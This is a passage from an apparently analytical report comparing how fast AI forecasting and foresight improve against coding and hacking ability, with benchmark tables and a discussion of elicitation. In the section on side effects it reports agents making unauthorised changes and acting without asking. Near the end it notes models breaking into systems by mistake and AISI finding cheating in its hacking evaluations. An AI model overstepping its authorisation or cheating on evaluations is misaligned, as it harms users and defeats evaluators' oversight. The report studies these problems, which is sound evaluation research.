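where both probabilities are those given to the outcome that occurred. Zero means a draw. At −20, the bots typically gave the true outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, since e^(−0.2) is about 0.82. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series:

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
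|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In July, Good Judgment said that Metaculus's Pros were winning every season "by a large margin". That was out of date by September, when Wilson (2026) reported on the spring season in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

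The Metaculus series and ForecastBench show similar current AI forecasting ability but different paths to it. ForecastBench suggests steady improvement since 2023. On Metaculus, the bots seemed to fall further behind the Pros until mid-2025, then caught up almost completely within a year. The early scores have margins of about ten points either way, so the apparent decline may be noise. The series measures only the gap between the two groups, so the Pros may also have improved. It is good evidence that the gap has nearly closed, but not of how quickly AI improved in any one year.

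Even with the teams at parity, the best individual forecasters in summer were Pros, who took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. De Neufville (2026) reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

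All these leading systems are specialised software built around general models, and the general models on their own were further behind. In May 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described them as approaching the accuracy of ordinary Metaculus users' combined forecast, which is still well below that of the Pros.

According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and it did. Some experts doubt that this reveals a special weakness at forecasting AI. If it does, matching superforecasters is less useful for predicting AI progress, the field where AI agents are likely to cause the most surprises.

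### Why an error score can't double

A time horizon can keep doubling because there is no longest possible task, but a Brier score can't fall below 0. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. GPT-4 had achieved 48% of the possible improvement from there, GPT-4.5 60% and the superforecasters 68%. GPT-4.5's 60% can't double, because the maximum is 100%. Brier scores could therefore never show the kind of growth that METR reports for coding, however fast forecasting improved.

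One could instead ask what share of the remaining gap AI closes each year. GPT-4 was 0.050 behind the superforecasters. If the best models improve by 0.016 a year from there, the result is:

| Year | Gap at the start | Share of the gap closed that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.034 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.018 | 89% |

On this measure, steady progress looks like rapid acceleration because the same yearly gain is divided by a smaller gap each year. The gap closes during the fourth year, and the measure no longer works after that.

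Measuring the distance to the best possible score would avoid that, but nobody knows what the best possible score is. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, 23 months apart, the time needed to halve the avoidable error depends almost entirely on the value one assumes:

| Assumed best possible score | GPT-4's avoidable error | GPT-4.5's avoidable error | Time to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 61 months |
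| 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 34 months |
| 0.07 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 24 months |
| 0.081 (the superforecasters' score) | 0.050 | 0.020 | 17 months |

The forecasting measure still shares no unit with METR's coding horizon, which has doubled every 4.3 months since 2023, and the range of forecasting figures comes from a guess about how predictable the world is. These figures therefore don't establish that forecasting grows 4 to 14 times more slowly than the coding horizon.

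### Predicting what an action will do

Scoring a forecast of an action's effects requires knowing what would have happened without the action. History can't be rerun to find out, so researchers use games. In Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, they can copy a saved game, change one thing and play on from both versions.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tried this in two small pilots, in which a civilization either changed its government to a republic or received 500 gold. All nine models forecast the altered game better when told about the change, so they could make some use of the information. The same project also found that models badly underestimated how often things go wrong, which matters for forecasting accidents. Models gave a value that a civilization's treasury should fall below only 10% of the time, but on the longest forecasts it did so about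 half the time.

In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with eleven models and also asked them how big each effect would be. A perfect answer scores 1, and predicting that the change will have no effect scores 0. In the main setting, every model scored below 0. Claude Opus 5 was best at −0.08, and the others ranged from −0.25 to −0.65. Chance events in the game limit even a forecaster with complete knowledge of it to about 0.39, but they can't explain scores below 0. The models shifted their forecasts too much, moving them as far after a change chosen to be irrelevant as after a real one. Most models still predicted the direction of an effect better than chance.

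Good forecasters in this game weren't reliably good at predicting effects. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities such as a civilization's wealth, but it scored half as much as Claude Opus 5 at predicting the direction of effects. The difference mattered when models advised another AI that was playing. In a comparison of four advisers, Kimi K3 was the strongest forecaster, but its plans did slightly worse than those the player revised alone. Plans from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better. These results are a reason not to use ForecastBench to measure how well an agent understands its own actions.

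Models predict better in more familiar domains. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then asked five models to predict how much each change would alter the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions shared 49% of their variation with the actual results. The shared variation was 38% for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for Kimi K3. All five models underestimated large effects, whereas models overreacted in Freeciv, so no single correction would fix both errors. Models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

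Other people make prediction harder. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had models simulate the board game Diplomacy to test plans. The plans did worse in the real game than in the simulation unless the models had the other players' moves in advance.

None of these tests covers several generations of models, but the eleven models in CivWorldBench differ enough in general ability to hint at how foresight changes with it. In the published scores, skill at forecasting quantities correlates at about 0.8 with an index of general capability, and skill at predicting the size of effects correlates at about 0.6. Predicting effects may therefore improve with general capability, but track it less closely than forecasting does. With only eleven models, though, the correlation for predicting effects could be anywhere from zero to almost 0.9.

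The closest thing to a comparison across generations is on a narrower question, whether a model can predict if it will succeed at a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, although newer Claude models were better. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) also found that larger models were not consistently better at predicting features of their own answers. When asked to write a question they would get wrong, nearly all the models wrote one they clearly knew the answer to.

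These results predate the models of 2026, and the weakness may come from how the models were trained. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how its surroundings would respond to its actions, and the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. If developers adopt such training widely, this kind of foresight could improve quickly without much change in ForecastBench scores.

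Alexander reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expect AI to improve gradually at forecasts of the form "if this happens, what follows?" They thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

### Side effects nobody asked about

Even when asked, models have trouble predicting counterintuitive consequences. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested them on the measured effects of real policies. They were right 79.6% of the time overall, but only 39% for fines on parents who pick up their children late from daycare. In the well-known study of such fines, lateness increased because parents treated the fine as a price.

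Agents at work usually aren't asked to predict side effects. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) separates the ability to work out a side effect from the habit of looking for one. Agents may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever they have read becomes fixed, so opening the wrong record can make the task impossible. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna all played perfectly when reading didn't fix anything. When it did, they and GPT-4o mini opened the harmful record in between a quarter and three quarters of attempts. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes by the three newer models, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. So these models could work out the side effect but often didn't check for it.

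Nothing helped GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024. This may reflect progress between generations, but the comparison is between one small, old model and three new ones, and DeepSeek Flash rarely made the mistake in the first place.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces tests of side effects from 2019 to 2024. In 2019, a method for training game-playing agents penalised actions that made some situations unreachable. In 2024, ToolEmu used a language model to imitate real tools, so that agents could make dangerous mistakes without causing harm. Each test has its own tasks and definition of harm, so their results together don't show a trend.

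*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the clearest recent snapshot, tested eleven models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked every change an agent made against a list of what the user had authorised. Agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, such as one to forward an email when two had the same subject, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, although they had been instructed to ask.

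| Model | Goal achieved | Unauthorised changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

Models with almost the same success rate differ more than threefold in unauthorised changes, so success at the task doesn't reliably indicate how well a model avoids side effects. Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. All eleven models are roughly the same age, so the results can't be used to estimate a growth rate. The test also records only what agents did, and an agent may foresee a side effect and go ahead anyway.

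OpenAI has come closest to a repeated measurement. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, it introduced a test of whether an agent avoids accidentally destroying data and preserves the user's changes. A request as simple as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to delete work permanently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has a section on the same subject, and OpenAI ran the test again on GPT-5.5 in April.

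Three releases in about three months are too few to show a trend. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.3-Codex on this problem by rewarding it for leaving a simulated user's conflicting edits alone. A better score could therefore mean that a model has learned to avoid one known accident without getting better at foreseeing others. Measuring growth would require testing old and new models on the same set of hidden side effects, which developers never train on. Nobody appears to have published such a series of results.

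## Adjusting for elicitation

A score depends on both the model and the elicitation, which includes the prompt, tools, scaffold, number of attempts and token limit. Better elicitation can raise a score without any change to the model. If researchers improve elicitation for one skill but not another, the two skills can seem to grow at different rates when they are growing at the same rate.

### One model, many scores

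*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and reading files. The simplest scaffold lets the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another makes it write a complete plan first, and the last divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. A software fault spoiled some of the Claude runs, and counting those as failures would halve the 28-point gap. The simplest scaffold also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

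With the spoiled runs excluded, the strongest Claude model was the most sensitive of the three to scaffolds on the harder questions. This runs against Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, so their effect may not shrink as models improve.

Extra attempts also raise scores. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) let models submit new answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam. This raised scores by 25 percentage points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they didn't. Hackers usually get such feedback because they can see whether an attack has worked, but forecasters don't learn the outcome until after the forecast is due.

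A model that fails a test might have succeeded with a prompt or tool that nobody tried, so a score is normally a lower bound on ability. The bound doesn't hold if the test gives help that real work wouldn't, such as feedback on each answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

The tightness of the bound depends partly on how much effort goes into elicitation. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time horizon study, and less on the others. Starace also cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62% with strong elicitation.

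### Fixing the budget or raising it

The simplest adjustment is to test every model under the same conditions. AISI does this for hacking, using a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even under the same conditions, though, a scaffold may suit one developer's models better than another's, and the same number of tokens can cost much more for one model than for another.

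Another approach is to raise the budget until scores level off. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published budgets with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Field | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
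| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains aren't directly comparable, because the budget less than doubled on the first two benchmarks but rose more than 600-fold on HealthBench. HealthBench scores had clearly levelled off, whereas all ten models tested on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

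Scores on some hacking tests level off early. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), raising the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly improved one unnamed model's score on Cybench. A plateau needn't be the limit of the model's ability, because McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits, caps on the number of steps or poor management of the model's memory can also produce one.

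If scores keep rising with the token budget, evaluators have to choose a budget at which to stop. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget raised success by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. Irregular, AISI's partner in that work, suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget rises, this cost first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for one model, but it will differ between models, so it doesn't give a common standard for a trend.

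Plotting score against budget avoids having to choose a single budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots results against dollars and shows that spending doesn't help every skill equally. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, success rose with spending, but on a benchmark of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some weaker models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. Each skill then has a growth rate for each budget.

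### Converting gains into computing power

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes measuring the benefit of a technique by the extra training that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score with the technique, and training a model to reach that score without it would take an estimated C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

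In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) generated 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model trained to check solutions picked the best. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that didn't have this help. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much computing power as training the smaller one, so the technique improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase.

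Gains on every skill can be measured in computing power, but the size of a technique's gain usually varies by skill. Training a model further on carefully cleaned scientific papers was worth more than 67 times the computing power on hard mathematics and only about 5 times on easier tests. Where no suitable larger model existed, the researchers had to extrapolate. One estimate was 1.2 million times, and they acknowledge that some of these figures seem implausibly high. They also note that some techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, help larger models more, which widens the gap between a model's plain score and its best score as models grow.

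### Converting gains into months

An elicitation gain can also be expressed as the time that ordinary progress would take to produce it. Lyptus Research's hacking study provides an example. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months:

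log₂(10.5 / 3.1) = 1.76 doublings

1.76 × 5.7 months = 10 months

With 2 million tokens per task, the best models would need about ten more months of progress to do what GPT-5.3 Codex could already do with 10 million. At the study's longer-run doubling time of 9.8 months, the same gain would take 17 months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes a passage from the study that places its two newest models above both trend lines. If growth really has sped up, the gain would take less than ten months.

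Some of the gain may come from luck, because the researchers reran only the tasks that the model had failed, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. A second attempt can succeed even if the extra tokens don't help. If a model solves a task 29% of the time, it solves it at least once in two independent attempts about 50% of the time. On a success curve with a slope of 0.6, tasks with a 29% success rate are about 1.5 doublings longer than those with a 50% rate. In the worst case, a second attempt alone could account for most of the 1.76 doublings. But if the model either always solves or always fails each task, a second attempt adds nothing.

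AISI's results suggest luck played a fairly small part. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. That is 2.8 doublings of the horizon for 4.3 doublings of the budget. At the same ratio, Lyptus's fivefold budget increase would give about 1.5 doublings of the horizon, or 8.6 months. The tasks and models differ, so this is only a rough check. Lyptus could have tested the role of luck directly by also rerunning the failures with the original budget.

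In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus estimates that good specialised software is worth about nine months of model progress in forecasting. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots scored 5 to 11 points per question above a plain version of the model, and new models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the bots' lead by this monthly gain gives a range of 5.6 to 12.2 months, with a midpoint of 8.9.

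Such software guides a model through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten describes a system that took five minutes and $8 to produce one forecast, using several copies of the model and citing 212 sources. In the tournament, winning bots typically called a model about 28 times per question, while the others typically called one 7 times.

The nine-month figure is probably a little too high for the software of 2025, because the top five in any tournament owe their places partly to luck. It may be too low for current software. Astral Codex Ten noted in summer 2026 that the estimate was about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it understated progress.

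The ten months for hacking and the nine for forecasting measure different things, so they don't show that elicitation matters equally in both. The hacking figure measures only the effect of a larger budget, while the forecasting figure includes everything the bot makers did. More importantly, each figure depends on how fast that skill was already growing. If forecasting improves slowly, nine months of progress is a small gain.

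### When the gap cancels out

Elicitation can make every score too low without affecting growth rates. Let the elicitation gap be the difference between the best a model could do and what a test records. Then:

measured ability = true ability − elicitation gap

Subtracting last year's values from this year's gives:

measured growth = true growth − yearly change in the gap

An elicitation error that shortens every measured time horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, because the factor cancels when two years are compared. But if the measured horizon goes from a quarter of the true horizon to an eighth of it within a year, measured growth is one doubling too low.

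Whether a gap is constant depends on the scale. If the measured horizon is always a quarter of the true one, the gap is always two doublings, but the gap in hours grows as the horizons grow.

Unequal changes in two skills' elicitation gaps distort a comparison of their growth rates. In a hypothetical case, two skills grow at the same rate on a shared scale. If researchers improve the scaffold for skill A but keep a token cap that holds back the newer model on skill B, skill A will appear to grow faster.

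| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| True growth in a year | 3 doublings | 3 doublings |
| Gap at the start | 2 doublings | 2 doublings |
| Gap at the end | 1 doubling | 3 doublings |
| Measured growth | 4 doublings | 2 doublings |

Skill A seems to grow twice as fast, but only because the two skills were tested differently. If both gaps had widened by one doubling, both measured growth rates would be too low, but the comparison between them would be right.

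Even a constant gap delays crossing dates, although it doesn't change growth rates. A gap of 1.76 doublings makes AI appear to reach a given level ten months late if the horizon doubles every 5.7 months, and 17 months late if it doubles every 9.8 months. The same gap therefore makes a slow-growing skill look further behind than a fast-growing one.

### Why a token cap can hide growth

The gap in hacking seems to be changing. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

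A token cap can understate growth in ability because longer tasks take more tokens. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Suppose an hour-long task takes 1 million tokens and the cap is 2.5 million. The cap doesn't affect a model that can do one-hour tasks, but a later model that can do eight-hour tasks runs out of tokens on anything longer than two and a half hours. The length of task the models can do has doubled three times, but the test records only 1.3 doublings.

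Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. Older models often lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly didn't help them succeed. In work with Irregular, AISI found that models from late 2025 onwards could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allowed.

However, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens to solve a given task on four of six benchmarks, including AISI's hacking tasks. A token cap therefore limits newer models less on those benchmarks, which helps explain how Claude Mythos Preview could finish AISI's longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* also found that most models had nearly stopped improving on Cybench after about 50 actions, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. A large budget can therefore compensate for weaker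 individual steps, and the newest or strongest model doesn't always benefit most from it.

AISI's correction could reverse the comparison with coding. Without it, hacking's doubling time is 4.7 months, slightly longer than the 4.2 months AISI calculated for coding. If hacking's growth is 60% faster than the 4.7-month figure implies, its doubling time falls to 2.9 months, and hacking is growing faster than coding.

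That conclusion would be premature. The 60% applies to the past year, while the 4.7 months covers the period since late 2024. AISI's rounded examples also show a smaller effect. At 2.5 million tokens, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes for one recent model to 2 hours at the current frontier, a gain of 1.6 doublings. At 50 million tokens, it rose from 4 hours to 14, a gain of 1.8 doublings, only about 14% more. Coding may also need a correction, and the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro suggest it would be smaller than the one for hacking. But all six models that McFadyen and colleagues ran on TerminalBench were still improving at the highest budget.

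When Lyptus gave one model a larger budget, its result rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which shows only that the earlier estimate of that model's level was too low. The Decoder reports that the researchers took the increase as a sign that they were underestimating the rate of progress. To show that, they would need to give older models the same budget increase and find that those models gained less.

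A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that elicitation gaps in general have shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now draws out much of the ability that once took clever prompting. This is compatible with AISI's finding, since the commenter is considering tests that give a model about the same budget as it had in training. The gap at that budget could shrink while the gain from much larger budgets grows.

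### Unequal effort

Elicitation effort in forecasting has changed over time. During the first four quarters of Metaculus's tournaments, bots that made a single call to a leading model could finish in the top five. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers surveyed used a leading model, and that differences in software began to show only then. A trend that begins with plain models and ends with specialised systems therefore includes some progress in software.

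ForecastBench's record has this problem because it runs from plain GPT-4 in March 2023 to systems such as Cassi's in July 2026. If Cassi's software is equivalent to nine months of model progress, and similar software would not have helped GPT-4, the record would show 49 months of apparent model progress in 40 months. Models would then seem to have improved about a fifth faster than they did, although the record would not overstate how fast the best available forecasts improved.

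Hacking tests get far more elicitation effort than tests of side effects. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the limit of their abilities, because an attacker could use every available method. That justifies long, expensive runs, although AISI's attempts at 50 million tokens cost only about $10 each on average. Tests of side effects have mostly used a standard setup, and nobody appears to have published a curve of scores against budget for them.

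Larger token budgets might not reveal much hidden ability there. AISI finds that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, and little where feedback is weak or absent. An agent can check whether it has broken into a system, but it can't check for a consequence it hasn't thought of. Reminders may help more than extra tokens. They prevented many mistakes in Zhang's time-travel experiment.

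An analyst may not always want to adjust for the effect of reminders. Scores with a reminder measure what a model can work out, but accidents depend on what it does without one. The top score is relevant for an attacker who can choose the best of many attempts, while the unprompted score is more relevant for an agent doing ordinary work. In the agent's case, if the reminded score rises faster than the unprompted one, the widening gap is part of the danger.

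## What the comparison can and cannot establish

The worry behind the whole comparison is that destructive skill, the ability to do damage through code and hacking, is outgrowing foresight. That argument needs six premises:

1. The two growth rates share a meaningful unit.
2. The tests represent the abilities they are meant to measure.
3. Elicitation is comparable for both skills.
4. The difference in growth is larger than the error in measuring it.
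5. Skill at forecasting public events can stand in for skill at foreseeing the effects of one's own actions.
6. A model that foresees harm acts on what it foresees.

The gap in growth rates could be real even if models' predictions of harm didn't affect their actions. But then better predictions wouldn't prevent accidents, and how fast they improve would matter much less.

### Pricing foresight in units of coding

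An analyst can turn the missing unit into something people can at least argue about. METR's coding horizon has doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that AI forecasts improved by about 0.016 Brier points a year. Let k be the number of coding doublings that count for as much as one whole Brier point. Then:

coding's lead in growth = 2.8 − 0.016k

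Coding's lead disappears when k is 175, which makes an improvement of 0.01 Brier points worth 1.75 doublings of task length. GPT-4 was 0.050 points behind the superforecasters, so at that rate closing the gap is worth 8.75 doublings, or a 430-fold increase in task length, such as from 4 minutes to 29 hours. Coding grew faster only if going from GPT-4's forecasts to the superforecasters' is a smaller advance than that.

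The view that programming ability climbed more than forecasting ability is defensible, because a program that takes 29 hours to write requires planning and memory that a 4-minute one doesn't, while GPT-4 and the superforecasters were doing the same kind of task with different accuracy. But GPT-4 forecast worse than the general public, and superforecasters are some of the best forecasters alive, so someone else could reasonably call the climb in forecasting larger, and no measurement would settle the disagreement.

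The argument would not need a shared unit if some kind of foresight had not grown at all, because zero growth is zero for any value of k. The best evidence of no growth is Barkan and colleagues' finding that newer models were mostly no better at predicting which tasks they would complete. But this finding covers one narrow skill in models from before 2026, and newer Claude models were an exception. A similar finding about current models' ability to predict side effects would support the argument better than any ratio of growth rates.

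### What the tests leave out

There is stronger evidence that hacking tests measure a real ability. Models that did well on AISI's short tasks went on to take over whole simulated networks, and Claude models have broken into real systems by mistake. But AISI says its short tasks cover only some of the skills that matter in real attacks.

AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can distort a trend if it becomes more common. Suppose a model's score rises from 60% to 80% in a year, while the share of its successes that come from cheating rises from 10% to 25%. The score without cheating has then risen only from 54% to 60%. But cheating on a hacking evaluation may itself be a form of hacking, so it isn't obvious that an analyst should exclude it.

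Forecasting tests need questions whose answers will become public, usually within weeks or months. Many of the consequences an agent should anticipate, such as a colleague losing a file, never appear in public records. Coding and hacking tests favor tasks that a computer can mark. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's more open-ended tasks.

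Choosing tasks that are easy to score probably exaggerates progress in coding more than in forecasting, because developers have trained their models heavily on programming tasks like those in benchmarks. This weakens the argument that foresight is falling behind. The choice of tasks wouldn't affect the comparison if it raised both growth rates equally.

### One agent or two champions

The best argument for treating elicitation as comparable is that both records show roughly the best results anyone could get from AI at the time. But the effort behind those results has changed at different rates. AISI's hacking trend is about 60% steeper with a larger token budget. In forecasting, Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised systems. In autumn 2025, Metaculus estimated that such software was equivalent to about nine months of progress. If both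 estimates are right, general models made about 15 months' worth of progress in a year, a quarter more than the specialised systems. This is only a rough indication, because the two estimates come from different methods.

Comparing the best hacking system with the best forecasting system is also wrong for accidents, because an accident involves one agent with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget. An agent that breaks into networks usually isn't running Cassi's forecasting software. A fair test would measure both skills in the same agent, under the conditions in which people use it. Nobody appears to have published such a test over several generations of models.

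### The error of a difference between two slopes

Suppose the same models take tests of skills A and B, and the analyst has a unit that both skills share. Fitting a line to each skill gives two slopes. The easiest way to find the error of the difference between them is to subtract the scores before fitting anything. For each model, calculate

d = score in A − score in B

and fit a single line to d against release date. The slope of this line is exactly the slope for A minus the slope for B. Its standard error is

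SE = s_d / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

where t is each model's release date, t̄ is the average release date, and s_d is the typical distance of the d values from the line. That distance depends on how far the models scatter around the separate lines for the two skills, s_A and s_B, and on the correlation r between those deviations:

s_d² = s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B

A model that is unusually good at coding for its release date is probably unusually good at hacking too. When deviations from the two trends are positively correlated (r > 0), part of the scatter cancels when one slope is subtracted from the other. The difference between the slopes is then more certain than their separate confidence intervals suggest. Checking whether those intervals overlap ignores the correlation, so it can miss a real difference in growth rates.

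For example, if the scatter is 0.5 doublings in each skill and r is 0.6, s_d is about 0.45. In this example, a new frontier model comes out every three months.

| Models | Period | Standard error, in doublings a year | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 months | 0.43 | ±1.2 |
| 9 | 2 years | 0.23 | ±0.55 |
| 13 | 3 years | 0.13 | ±0.29 |

AISI's doubling times of 4.2 months for coding and 4.7 months for hacking differ by 0.30 doublings a year. With six models over 15 months, roughly the period behind AISI's estimate, the margin of error would be four times that size. Three years of models would barely be enough to detect the difference. The real margin is probably wider, because successive models from one company share data and methods, so they aren't fully independent evidence. METR and AISI also tested slightly different models, so the scatter in their results can't cancel completely.

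Some differences are still large enough to detect. METR's 2025 comparison of fields put self-driving at about 0.6 doublings a year and software at two or more, a difference that would exceed the widest margin in the table.

Selecting only the best models adds another error. Suppose every measured horizon has a random error of 0.5 doublings. If two models are equally capable, the higher scorer will look 0.28 doublings better than it is, on average. With eight equally capable models, the top scorer will look 0.71 doublings better. If the number of close competitors rises from two to eight over two years, the frontier will therefore seem to grow by an extra 0.2 doublings a year. ForecastBench has had hundreds of entries, many more than the number of models METR has tested, so this error could easily differ between skills. Selection also reduces the benefit of pairing, because the best coder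 and the best forecaster are often different systems.

The newest scores are the least certain because the tests are saturated, and the scores at either end of the period affect the slope most. With nine quarterly models, an error of one doubling in the last score changes the slope by 0.27 doublings a year. If Claude Opus 4.6 were the last of the nine, the uncertainty in its 12-hour horizon, which Cotra puts at 5.3 to 66 hours, could by itself lower the slope by up to 0.31 or raise it by up to 0.66. Adding long tasks reduces this uncertainty. METR (2026) got much tighter intervals for recent models after increasing its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but AISI's hacking series had only six tasks that long.

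Testing more models doesn't remove errors in the tasks. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in METR's human times, the uncertainty intervals for the models' time horizons widened by only 14%. But different people supplied the times for the hacking tasks, so errors in those times won't cancel errors in METR's.

Even comparisons on a single scale can be very uncertain. METR's researchers had access to internal data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports their conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. A comparison of coding with forecasting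 has all these sources of error, plus the uncertainty about k.

### Why a good forecaster can be a bad adviser

Consider an agent that looks after servers and has learned from past records. Engineers mostly restart servers that are already failing:

| Server | Share of all servers | Share restarted | Chance of an outage if restarted | Chance of an outage if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 10% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
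| Healthy | 90% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

About 20% of the restarted servers go down, compared with about 2% of the others. A model that predicts these two figures is an excellent forecaster. An agent that used them to choose its actions would avoid restarting servers, even though restarting a failing server halves its risk of going down.

The best defence of using forecasting scores as a stand-in is that more forecasting can correct this mistake. If the agent asks separately about failing and healthy servers, it gets the right answer for each. Alexander reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see a causal forecast as basically a combination of such conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast, but an AI could do it with little compute. At least one company already tries something similar, though there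 are no studies of how well it works.

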